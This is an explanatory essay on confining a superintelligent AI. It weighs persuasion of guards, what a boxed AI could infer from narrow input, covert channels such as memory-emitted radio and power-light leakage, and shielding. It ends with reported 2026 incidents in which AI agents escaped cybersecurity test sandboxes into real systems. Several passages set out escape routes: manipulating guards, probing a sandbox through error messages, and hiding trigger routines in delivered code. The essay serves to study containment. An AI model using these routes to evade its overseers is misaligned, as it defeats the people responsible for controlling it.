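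MIRI replied that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being able to do whatever they like, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over us. Animal brain sizes aren't a good guide, since the speed differences Bostrom had in mind are far larger than any between an elephant and a mouse. An AI could also understand morality without adopting it, much as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It would have to appear moral throughout a long conversation, but human swindlers often manage that.

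The animal comparisons made by each side don't settle how much better than a human a persuader could be. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this room for improvement "headroom". Noughts and crosses has almost none, because a competent adult already plays perfectly. Other tasks have little because they are so hard that extra ability soon stops helping. Grace guesses that most of the important tasks have a lot of headroom, but describes a possible world in which persuasion does not. In that world, human behaviour can't be manipulated much beyond what people have already explored, and the public soon learns to resist better advertisements. In a separate scenario, where intelligence brings no overwhelming advantage but AI systems are very persuasive speakers, she sees a constant risk that people will willingly give these systems power after hearing moving claims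 that the systems are oppressed.

A lack of resources might also limit how persuasive an AI can be. A superhuman chess program that starts with half its pieces can lose to a mediocre player, because no sequence of good moves makes up for the missing pieces. Persuasion often depends on resources too. An employer can offer a salary and a friend can offer company, while a confined AI can offer only text. But that text may be very valuable. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian imperial family largely because they believed he could help their haemophiliac son, and an AI that really could treat a guard's child would have a stronger claim on the guard than Rasputin had on the family. Keepers can remove this advantage by not letting the AI learn who its guards are.

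Another possible limit is chaos, in the mathematical sense. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. If the error doubles every hour, an observer who measures a thousand times more precisely gains only about ten more hours of useful prediction. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how unpredictable this makes a whole person's behaviour. If the effect is large, even a superintelligence couldn't predict the guard's responses far enough ahead to plan a long conversation.

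A superintelligence might not need to predict a conversation in order to steer it. A salesperson can't predict a customer's next sentence either, but listens and adjusts. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that can't be corrected along the way, but a much smaller one in a conversation, where every reply brings new information. Keepers therefore have a reason to keep conversations short and change guards often.

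### Where the two sides disagree

People who argue about "superpersuasion" often mean different things by it. Some imagine only very good arguments, while others include blackmail, bribery and deception. One scale ranks persuasive power by what the AI could get people to do.

| Level | What the AI could do | Nearest human example |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade less well than a friend or a good salesperson | A clumsy salesperson |
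| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a good salesperson | The best seller at a car dealership |
| Charismatic leader | Give people new goals to which they devote their lives | Founders of mass movements |
| Many leaders at once | Do this to a great many people, with a different appeal to each | Religions and advertising, in part |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do | Hypnosis, if it is real |
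| Full control | Make someone do anything their body can do | None |

In the experiments, AI was more persuasive than ordinary humans in short text conversations. They don't show that it has reached the level of a charismatic leader, since no listener took up a new cause for life. Caplan rejects full control, but he could still accept everything up to the fourth level. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more sceptical. 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025) lists him as believing that even a superhuman AI would not be all that persuasive.

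The middle levels of persuasion may be enough for an AI that wants power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike computers, notice strange events and push back, so nobody can hack them overnight. The essay answers that some historical figures did take over nations, and that an AI could pick several promising people and help them do the same. This is a fair reply to the claim that resistance always works. But those figures had followers, newspapers and often soldiers, and they rose when many people already wanted someone like them. An AI would first have to get out of its box, or at least reach the people it meant to help.

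How persuasive a confined AI must be to get out depends on its guard. The skill of a good salesperson may be enough to persuade a guard who half wants to release it, but persuading one who has resolved never to do so might take something close to the hypnotic level. A firm limit on persuasion would therefore prevent the AI from talking the second guard into releasing it, but would not stop it from hiring strangers once it had an outside account.

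### The brain as an insecure system

Yudkowsky published a reply to the sceptics in 2026, written as a quiz show with two contestants. The sceptical contestant says that humans are ornery and can always refuse to believe what the AI tells them. The other, who has long experience in computer security, thinks the AI could get past the guard without winning a debate. It could treat the guard's brain as a system made of parts and search for an input that leads to behaviour useful to the AI, as a security expert searches for a way into a program.

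On this view, human brains have terrible security. We would call a program insecure if certain inputs could make it accept a false statement, and everybody accepts false statements. The old hand adds that stubbornness can itself be useful to the AI. A man who is sure that no words can move him may feel that he has won, yet come to believe something that helps the AI, namely that he can safely talk to a superintelligence for as long as he likes.

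That last step has many human precedents. Swindlers often succeed with people who think they are too clever to be swindled, and several gatekeepers in the role-plays were confident before they lost or nearly lost. The step also exposes a gap in the plan of always saying no, because a guard who never opens the box may still run the AI's code or follow its advice.

Some inputs bypass a person's judgement altogether. Flashing lights, for example, can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Artificial neural networks have a related weakness. Someone who knows a network's internal settings can often find a tiny change to a picture that makes the network misclassify it. But a seizure only disrupts the brain, which is presumably much easier than making a person stand up, walk to a cupboard and plug in a particular cable. No human has found a string of words that controls an unwilling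 listener in this way.

The comparison with software is weakest in how the AI would search. Someone attacking a program can usually get a copy of it, try millions of inputs and restart it after every crash. The AI could not copy or restart a guard, who would also remember failed attempts. With one message every 92 seconds, it could send about 310 messages in an eight-hour shift, and a strange one might end the conversation for good. The AI would therefore have to do nearly all of its searching internally, using its own model of the guard.

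The AI's success would depend on how accurately it modeled the guard. Training on human writing would teach it a great deal about people in general, which is probably enough to make it a good salesman. Finding an odd sentence that works on one particular guard would take much more detailed knowledge of that guard's brain, which the AI would have to infer from whatever the guard typed. Yudkowsky is right that an untrained guard's resolve doesn't prove the confinement is secure, but his argument doesn't show that more exotic ways of influencing the guard exist, or that an AI could find them through a text-only channel.

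## What an AI could learn through a narrow input

Any escape plan, whether it involves persuading a guard or exploiting a software flaw, depends on what the AI knows about its surroundings. Its keepers could therefore let in very little information. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that this would help much less than they expect. In the story, humanity is the confined mind, and it receives information about the outside world at one bit per second.

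### Humanity in the box

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. About once a second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, with the changes timed to reach Earth at regular intervals. People treat brighter and dimmer as the two values of a bit and look for patterns.

| Time since the start | What has arrived | What people infer |
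|---|---|---|
| 96 seconds | Three similar groups of 32 bits | The message is redundant and comes in units of 32 bits |
| 4.5 hours | 16,384 bits, after which the pattern nearly repeats | The units form rows of 512, and each unit holds four 8-bit values |
| 7 weeks | A first grid of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits | The grid shows either objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton (cells that change by a fixed rule) |
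| 10 years | A second grid | The objects have moved slightly, and the automaton theories are wrong |
| 20 years | A third grid | The laws of motion need a major correction for acceleration |
| 40 years | A fifth grid | Almost nothing, because it looks as predicted |

To guard against theories that fit only in hindsight, they occasionally show brilliant students the first 32 rows of the first grid and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

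The input is very slow, but five grids still add up to about 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph from a phone.

Thousands of years later, people work out that the senders are rather dim creatures with tentacles, whose computer is simulating our universe, and who are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity pretends to be stupid too. Once the aliens explain how to signal back, people spend about thirty of the aliens' minutes studying their psychology and persuading them to grant Internet access. People learn the network protocols in five more minutes and then easily break into the aliens' computers. Humanity uses a cover story and stolen money to get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials, which produces tiny machines that humanity controls.

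The story therefore doesn't show an escape without persuasion. The aliens know whom they are talking to when they grant network access, so this is direct persuasion. The alien with the vials is a dupe who works for pay. Everything after the grant of access depends on it, and if the aliens had refused, the prisoner would have been very well informed but still confined.

The story also gives its prisoner, humanity, half a billion years to think while three days pass for the aliens. People therefore think about 60 billion times faster than their keepers. At the millionfold speed that Vinge and Bostrom discussed, the same amount of thinking would take 500 years of the aliens' time. Because this is fiction, Yudkowsky could also decide that the theories worked. The story is best read as an illustration of an argument about evidence, and that argument can be checked separately.

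### How much a bit can tell

Yudkowsky wrote the story for people who had told him that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. He agreed there is a limit, but thought they had no idea how high it was.

As mentioned earlier, a bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose each hypothesis predicts either 0 or 1 for the next bit, and the hypotheses that predict 1 have a total probability of *p*. If a 1 arrives, it eliminates 1 − *p* of the probability, and if a 0 arrives, it eliminates *p*. The expected amount eliminated is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. A single bit can eliminate far more than half, but only when its value was improbable.

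Each bit of information can halve the number of possibilities, so 33 bits can distinguish 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possibilities. That is enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive. At eight bits per character, 33 bits is just over four characters of text.

The bits have to be well chosen, however. The AI learns almost nothing from the fact that a guard has two eyes. A birthday without the year provides about 8.5 bits, and living in a particular town of 8,000 people provides about 20. Together with the guard's sex, these facts leave about eleven candidates, and the guard's age would probably identify the right one. But the AI also needs a list of the people in the town, which these bits don't supply.

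A reasoner who uses data inefficiently can also find the right hypothesis with little of it. Finding the right one among a billion takes 30 bits if each bit eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, and about 72 if each eliminates only a quarter.

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It starts with every program a computer could run and keeps those whose output begins with the data so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is its length in bits, and the prediction of what comes next is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. A theory 100 bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight, and the data must favour it by more than 100 bits before its weight exceeds the rival's.

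This is why so little data might be enough to find the laws of physics. If the basic equations would fit into a few thousand bits, a short video contains far more bits than are needed to identify the equations, provided it contains the right ones. Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce the data or run forever without producing it. Yudkowsky used it only to show the upper limit on what can be learned from data, and he placed his fictional physicists far below that limit.

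### What cleverness cannot recover

Yudkowsky named two further limits. A redundant message can't convey more information than its compressed version, so the four million bits of the first grid contain much less than four million bits of information. And a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

A random key is the clearest example of something the AI could not work out by reasoning alone. Suppose the keepers choose a 128-bit key by tossing coins, and nothing the AI sees depends on the result. After a century of thought, every key is still as likely as it was at the start, and a single guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of being right. A password made up by a guard is much less safe, because people often choose names and dates.

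If the AI can see a long message encrypted with that key, the message usually contains enough information to identify the key, since only one key turns it into sensible text. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would find the key, but a real AI would have to try an impossible number of keys unless it found a flaw in the cipher or a copy of the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, a real AI should be able to extract almost no structure from a well-encrypted file, even if the original file was only a million zeros.

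The facts most useful to a confined AI are usually neither completely random nor easy to infer. One reader of *That Alien Message* doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many alien species might have made the same video. Another replied that the correlation is probably not exactly zero, since a world's physics affects what kinds of minds can exist there. This is true, but the AI could learn very little from a weak correlation. The second reader agreed that the AI would need more direct evidence, such as answers to its questions, before it could manipulate anyone.

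### The falling apple

Yudkowsky also claimed that in our own universe, a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple. He added that it might still prefer Newton's theory. In April 2023, the computational physicist titotal published a long rebuttal.

He accepted that the first few frames would teach the AI a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. The AI could guess from this that it is looking at a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. But the AI would soon learn little from each new frame, because it could have predicted almost everything in frame 21 from the first 20.

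More importantly, the frames don't show that masses attract each other, which is the central claim of Newton's theory. Two apples falling side by side visibly accelerate towards the ground, but not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed large lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure this kind of force in the eighteenth century, an experiment that, as titotal remarked, nobody performs by accident.

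Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or apples might carry an unseen property similar to electric charge. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to believe in an object outside the picture with about 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in it. It would also have to learn how gravity changes with distance, but over a two-metre fall the Earth's pull increases by less than one part in a million, which no webcam could detect.

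General relativity is even harder to detect. Its classic tests involved a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal also invited his readers to deduce general relativity from one picture of an apple and another of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

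Defenders of the original claim answer that the trick pictures lack the traces of real optics that a photograph might contain, such as the way a lens separates colours. This helps their case less than it seems to, because an ordinary camera records only three numbers for the light at each point, and nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from them.

They also point out that a mind that had spent ages on pure mathematics might find Einstein's curved spacetime about as simple as Newton's forces. Einstein was confident in his theory before astronomers confirmed it. But he already knew a great deal about electricity, magnetism and the speed of light, which gave him reasons to think in terms of spacetime that three frames of an apple would not supply.

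The argument from short equations has a weakness too. A program that reproduces the video must describe the laws of physics, but also a planet, an apple, a camera, and how the camera turns light into numbers. Describing these may take much more code than the laws do, so the shortest program might use strange laws that make the rest shorter to describe. Nobody has calculated whether it would.

The best defence of Yudkowsky's claim is that it is weaker than his critics often suggest. He said the AI would consider general relativity as one hypothesis, not that it would believe it. This is plausible for a mind that can list millions of theories, but it makes the claim much less important for confinement, because an AI can't build a working device on a theory that is only one of thousands it is still considering. titotal makes the same point when he asks whether the AI could use the knowledge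 to achieve anything. He also doubts that his argument will reassure many people, because no real AI would be limited to a few frames.

### The cost of finding the right theory

Even when the data contain the answer, the AI has to find it. Suppose the right theory is a program of only 64 bytes. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, programs of that length. If every atom in the observable universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would test about 3 × 10¹⁰⁷, enough to cover programs of up to 44 bytes.

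Nobody searches like this. A mathematician who sees a grid of numbers will soon wonder whether it is a picture of a three-dimensional scene, and will then improve that guess step by step. The two sides mainly disagree about how much an AI could learn with such shortcuts.

In a small experiment in 2022, readers of LessWrong received a binary file with no explanation and had to find the short program that had generated it. They succeeded in two days. It helped that the file used a standard format for decimal numbers and that each number depended on only one or two earlier ones.

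A follow-up, *Challenge*, presented the output of a program that was about as short as the first solution but took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. *Challenge* predicted that nobody would be able to work backwards from the output. The length of a theory is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to discover. Nature may be easier to work out than a deliberate puzzle, but a keeper who wanted to hide something could use a program like the one in *Challenge*.

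Another obstacle is that a neural network can learn to predict what it observes without learning the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions of other forces were poor, and the formula that best summarised them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

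In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the cause was largely the network's built-in assumptions. The network had enough data, having trained on 20 billion tokens, far more than the 21 million bits in the story's five grids. But it had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training it had no information that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, gave their networks continuous coordinates, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

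A network that could look far back fitted an ellipse to the planet's whole path, as Kepler had done. When it could see only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as Newton had. These were small networks, and a superintelligence could presumably try both approaches for itself. But the result supports one of the sceptics' points, that accurate predictions don't guarantee an understanding that carries over to new tasks. An AI would need that kind of understanding to do something its keepers have never let it observe.

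### Does better prediction bring more power?

Another sceptical argument is that even if the AI predicts well, it may gain little from doing so. An insurer whose policy pays $1 million after an accident must charge at least $100,000 to break even if it is 90% sure that the customer will be safe. At 99% it must charge $10,000, and at 99.9%, $1,000. Each step cuts the insurer's errors by a factor of ten, but the first lowers the break-even price by $90,000 and the second by only $9,000. If intelligence mainly improves predictions that are already good, its benefits shrink quickly.

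This argument works best for tasks at which people are already nearly perfect. Two people who both get full marks in a children's arithmetic test may differ enormously in mathematical ability. A more intelligent mind may also find new things to predict that earlier minds had no idea how to approach. Some tasks have sharp thresholds. An attack on a sandbox usually either works or fails, so the last small piece of knowledge can be worth more than all the others. Contests between opponents are also a recognised exception to the insurance argument, and confinement is such a contest.

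*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* answers the sceptics with a human example. Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for recognising places from photographs, correctly guessed that a picture of plain blue sky came from Indonesia. Most people would have said that nothing in the picture showed where it was taken. A video of his best guesses leaves out his failures, so it doesn't show how reliable he is. He had also studied a vast number of pictures beforehand, so his skill shows how much a trained observer can read from a small input, not that an observer could deduce a world from nothing.

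### What a trained model still has to find out

In the story, humanity has to infer the aliens' physics and psychology from what they send, and can study their network protocols and physics papers only after the aliens grant it Internet access. One reader objected that even the story's humans could decode the grids only because they had a whole world of experience to draw on. This objection is much weaker for current models, because their training on Internet text covers general relativity, network protocols and a great deal of human psychology before they see their first webcam frame.

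A confined model lacks knowledge of its own surroundings, but even a narrow input can tell it a lot about them. If the model already knows 1,000 versions of a program and the flaws in each, ten bits are enough to identify the version that is running, and a single error message could contain them. The model would have much more trouble learning about software that the laboratory wrote for itself and never published, or about a cable that somebody moved last week, because general knowledge can suggest where to look but can't supply those details.

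It also matters whether the AI can act. In the story, people spend a very long time passively watching grids arrive. Programmers trying to understand an unknown file format usually experiment instead. They change one byte, give the file back to the program that reads it, and see what error appears. An AI that can run code could test its sandbox the same way, choosing each test to eliminate as many possibilities as it can. Its keepers would therefore have to treat every error message, delay and refusal as part of its input. They could also change the sandbox's setup often and randomize its details, so that the AI would have to observe them afresh each time instead of working them out in advance.

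## Signals that escape from a sealed computer

Keepers who limit what an AI can learn also have to limit what it can send. Lampson (1973) examined this problem for ordinary programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Suppose a customer runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, and wants to be sure it won't pass the customer's data to the program's owner.

The crudest leak on Lampson's list is a file that the program writes into its owner's directory. More subtly, the program can encode part of the data in the amount it charges, because the owner gets a copy of the bill. A strict format for bills limits this to between a few bits and tens of bits. Programs can also communicate through file locks. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open, so one program can signal a bit by opening or closing a file that a second program keeps trying to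 use. With one file for the data and two more to keep time, the two programs can exchange a steady stream of bits.

Lampson's example of a covert channel is a program's effect on the speed of the whole machine. A program that alternates between heavy and light work can signal to any other program that measures the slowdown. Lampson pointed out that as long as the effect isn't zero, a suitable code will get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

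Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even routine input and output can reveal something. He proposed instead that the customer fix the bill and the load on the machine in advance. The operating system would then enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Customers who found this too expensive could limit the leak and accept what remained.

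In all of these examples, the program's owner knows how to read the data and is waiting for it, in person or through another program, but a confined AI may have no such owner.

### A circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a channel that appeared without anyone trying to create it. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. An evolutionary algorithm generated ways of wiring ten transistors together on a board of programmable switches, tested each circuit in real hardware, and combined the best into new candidates. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

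Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Layzell had to reward strong output, even if it was only noise, to get the search started. These circuits seem to have got this reward by amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. Some of the successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

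The circuits received radio signals but did not transmit any, so the signals were an unplanned input rather than a leak. This input has no data rate because nobody was sending a message, and the only known range is the distance to PCs in the same laboratory. The case shows that a designer can miss a channel even when nothing in the box is looking for one.

The search could rewire the hardware and received a score after every attempt, two advantages that a confined AI would usually lack. An AI trying to send a radio signal from an ordinary server could change only what the chips compute, and it would get no feedback on whether anything outside had received the signal. Thought alone might not have been enough to design the oscillators, since they failed to oscillate in simulation even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance that Layzell expected.

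### Memory that transmits and a light that leaks

In *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015) transmitted data from a computer with no network connection. Their program used particular memory operations to produce radio waves at mobile phone frequencies, and strengthened them by using several memory channels at once. A standard phone picked up the signal from 1 to 5.5 metres away, and an affordable dedicated receiver picked it up from more than 30 metres.

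The sealed computer needed no extra hardware, but it had to be running the researchers' program already. The researchers had also altered the phone's radio firmware, because an ordinary phone would have treated the signal as interference.

*Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no malicious program on the target. A processor's power consumption varies slightly as it uses a secret key. In many devices the power light is wired directly to the same supply, so its brightness or colour varies too, and the attack records these changes with an ordinary camera. Such a camera takes about 60 frames a second, too slow to capture the changes frame by frame. But most cameras record each frame row by row, so when the light fills the whole picture, each row is a separate measurement. This raised the rate to about 60,000 a second.

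The researchers recovered a 256-bit key from a smart card by filming the card reader's light with a hijacked security camera 16 metres away. They also recovered a 378-bit key from a phone by filming the light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub.

Schneier on Security's *Power LED Side-Channel Attack* (2023) notes that the camera had to film for 65 minutes while the reader used the key continuously, and that at long range the room lights had to be off. Recovering a 256-bit key in that time works out to about one bit every 15 seconds. The method also required flawed encryption software, and Nassi and colleagues say that up-to-date software prevents both attacks they demonstrated.

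*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the nervous system, distinguishes covert channels, in which a compromised device deliberately encodes a message, from side channels, in which a device leaks information merely by operating. GSMem is a covert channel, so an AI inside the box could in principle act as the sender. The power light is a side channel, and in that attack the people outside with the camera supplied all the intelligence. It would help someone steal secrets from the box, but it could help the AI only if its keepers gave it a camera that it could aim at their equipment. The AI might then read their keys.

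### What Yudkowsky infers

Both attacks appear in Yudkowsky's quiz show. The sceptical contestant says that any flicker in a power light would be too faint and too fast for a camera, then learns that people have already detected it with one. The host also asks whether a superintelligence could still communicate with the world from inside a computer stripped of its Wi-Fi, USB ports, lights, speakers and hard drive, with little left but a processor and memory. The host gives GSMem as proof that it could. Yudkowsky also uses Rowhammer, in which rapid memory access changes neighbouring bits, to make a similar point about proofs of software safety.

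Yudkowsky is criticizing people who hear of something that sounds hard, can't immediately see how to do it, and conclude with great confidence that it is impossible. Human researchers who started from very restricted positions have repeatedly proved such people wrong, so a superintelligence could presumably do more. Yudkowsky doesn't think it could do everything, and in the same quiz he rules out travelling much faster than light.

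This is convincing as an argument about channels. Most engineers would not have listed memory chips as a possible radio transmitter before somebody used them as one, and the keepers of a superintelligence should expect to have missed something too. A confined AI wouldn't have to rediscover these methods, because the papers describing them are probably in its training data.

The precedents are a biased sample, however, because researchers publish the attacks that work. These attacks also had a lot of help from outside the sealed machine. Guri's team could stand beside the receiver, see which signals arrived and adjust the program until it worked. A confined AI would have to get the signal right without seeing the result. It would know the physics and perhaps the model of its processor, but not what equipment was in the next room.

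### Who is listening?

A signal has no effect until something receives it and responds. The air-gap demonstrations relied on a receiver that the attackers had prepared or an observer who knew what to look for, and most recent work does too. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) sent data from a computer's speakers to a smartwatch, using sound too high for most people to hear. The signal carried up to 50 bits a second over more than six metres, but an attacker would first have to infect both the computer and the watch. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) signalled by switching USB devices on and off. The receiver was either an app on a charging phone, which read the bits from the battery status, or a person watching a light on a mouse. Some combinations of computer and device gave no usable signal.

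By default, nobody is listening for a message from a confined AI. In Yudkowsky's story about humanity in the box, people noticed the message because stars became 256 times brighter. Few people would notice a faint flutter in a building's radio noise, and those who did would probably blame a faulty power supply.

The objection is weaker now because some signals can reach equipment that nobody prepared. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the leakage from a video cable so precisely that commercial LoRa receivers could pick it up. LoRa is a long-range radio system for small devices such as sensors and meters, and its receivers are already installed in many areas. An AI might therefore get a well-formed message into a stranger's network without anyone's help.

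Getting a message into a network would not by itself give the AI control of anything there. A network normally discards messages from devices it doesn't recognise, so the AI would need a valid identity or a flaw in the receiving software. Such flaws exist, but the AI would have to guess which version of the software was running and attack it without seeing any error messages.

Staat, Davidovich and Paar showed in *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) that radio can also carry messages into a computer. Small computers that control other equipment often have no radio, but their wiring and voltage-measuring circuits are slightly sensitive to radio waves. Malicious code on such a device can use that sensitivity to receive commands. This is a deliberate version of what Layzell's circuits did by accident. If an AI controlled similar hardware, an accomplice outside could answer its messages, but the accomplice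 would have to exist already and know how to reach the AI.

The AI might instead signal to people. An engineer who notices a status light blinking in Morse code can read the message without special equipment. But if the engineer knows the message comes from the AI, the escape still depends on the AI directly persuading the engineer to do something.

A more worrying route combines a covert signal with the output the keepers asked for. Suppose the AI writes software for them, and they install it on a computer outside the box. The software could contain a hidden routine that does nothing until it detects a certain pattern in sound, radio noise or network delays. Tests would show only normal behaviour, because the pattern would be absent. The AI would then have a receiver outside the box without having persuaded anyone to release it. Nobody has demonstrated this with a confined AI, and careful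 inspection of the code might expose the routine. But software that leaves the box could also do harm without any signal, so keepers need to check it however well the box is shielded.

### How much could leave

Even with a perfect receiver, most of these channels are slow. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to send such a model, a one-kilobyte message and a 256-bit key. It uses the highest rates that Guri reports for the smartwatch and that Choi and colleagues list for the other channels, including their own.

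| What carries the signal | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One-kilobyte message | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat | 0.002 (8 an hour) | 32 hours | 42 days | 114 million years |
| USB devices switching on and off | 1 | 4 minutes | 2 hours | 250,000 years |
| Ultrasound to a smartwatch | 50 | 5 seconds | 3 minutes | 5,000 years |
| Radio waves from a USB connection | 640 | 0.4 seconds | 13 seconds | 400 years |
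| Current in the mains wiring | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 8 seconds | 250 years |

A one-gigabit-per-second network connection, by contrast, would transmit the whole model in a little over two hours, so an AI that wants to copy itself elsewhere would do much better to find a way onto a network.

If 10,000 machines each sent a different part of the model at 1,000 bits a second, the transfer would take about nine days instead of 250 years, but somebody would need receivers that could tell 10,000 signals apart. The AI could also send a smaller program over a single channel. One gigabyte would take three months, though a model that small would probably be much less capable than the original. Either plan needs a receiver that works for days or months without anyone noticing.

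Keepers can rely on a slow channel to keep a large model inside, but the AI could still do harm by sending a short message through it. One kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, enough for a request to a person, or it could hold a password or a small program. If someone outside already has an encrypted copy of the model, the AI needs to send only the key. A single bit is enough to signal an accomplice who is waiting to begin.

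*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, calls blocking every bit "likely futile" because a sender has the advantage on very slow channels. The results of almost any useful computation are too large to send through such channels. The remaining danger is that the machines do a long computation in secret and then signal a very short result.

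According to the proposal, its defences would probably not stop every leak, and some of the remaining ones closely resemble Lampson's. The machines could vary the timing or order of their answers, or hide information in the answers themselves. They could also decline to answer certain questions and make the silence look like a hardware fault. These signals travel along the official connection, so they reach people and programs that are already reading the machines' output. The proposal recommends checking separately how much computing the machines have done, since a short message is less likely to be dangerous if the AI couldn't do much secret work before sending it.

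### Shielding the box

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn in *The AGI Containment Problem* that an AI could communicate with outside observers by adjusting the details of its computation. They do not consider an air gap sufficient. Technology for blocking radio emissions exists, they note, but it is mainly military, and developers may create connections to get round technical problems. For example, an engineer who runs a cable into a shielded room to save time would undermine the shielding.

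No single shield stops every kind of signal. A Faraday cage blocks ordinary radio waves, but *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* cites a method that uses magnetic fields to get information out of a caged computer. Against sound, the most effective defense Guri describes is removing all speakers and microphones, which he calls "audio-gapping". Jamming the frequencies may interfere with medical and industrial sensors, and harmless machinery can set off ultrasonic alarms. Keepers can also ban watches and phones, though people may ignore the ban.

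Distance also helps. When Guri used a laptop's speakers, the watch received 5 bits a second without errors up to nine metres away. At 50 bits a second, one bit in eight was wrong at six metres, and the message was lost at eight metres. Choi and colleagues detected radio signals from their USB method only when the antenna touched the cable. The switching used in that method can also produce notifications on the computer and interrupt connected devices, so keepers who record these events have a good chance of noticing it.

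The people confining an AI can take precautions that most offices can't. They can choose an isolated building, remove every device the AI doesn't need, and filter the power supply. They can also run meaningless computations alongside the AI to make its activity harder to pick out, as Lampson suggested doing with pointless disk accesses. These measures cost money and make the system less convenient to use. Babcock and colleagues feared that developers would not adopt safeguards that put them at a competitive disadvantage.

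## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Signals that escape from sealed computers are slow, and usually nobody is listening for them. The AI agents that got into other organisations' systems in 2026 used ordinary network connections. These can be a million times faster than the fastest of those signals, and they lead to computers that respond. An agent here means a language model that carries out a long task on its own, running commands and using the results to choose its next step.

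All four cases below took place during cybersecurity tests, in which developers or government testers ask a model to break into something to find out how dangerous it could be. In at least three of the cases, they had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour.

| Event | Confinement | Opening | What the AI reached | Apparent aim | Did it persuade anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
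| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Separate sandboxes for about 1,200 agents | A weakness that let agents break out, and a message board they were not supposed to have | Hugging Face's live systems | To learn how a benchmark scored them | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Test environments that were supposed to be offline | An internet connection left open by mistake | Systems of several real organisations | To find the secret data in an exercise | No, but 15 systems installed a malicious package |
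| AISI's incident, July | Virtual machines with internet access | The connection that the testers had allowed | A real software project and its developers | To solve an exercise | It tried, and the maintainer refused |
| Zero Energy tests, reported in December | A simulated company network | Flaws nobody had planted, plus extra access from a setup error | The simulated network only | To solve an exercise | No |

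### Breaking out to study the scorer

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic recounted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

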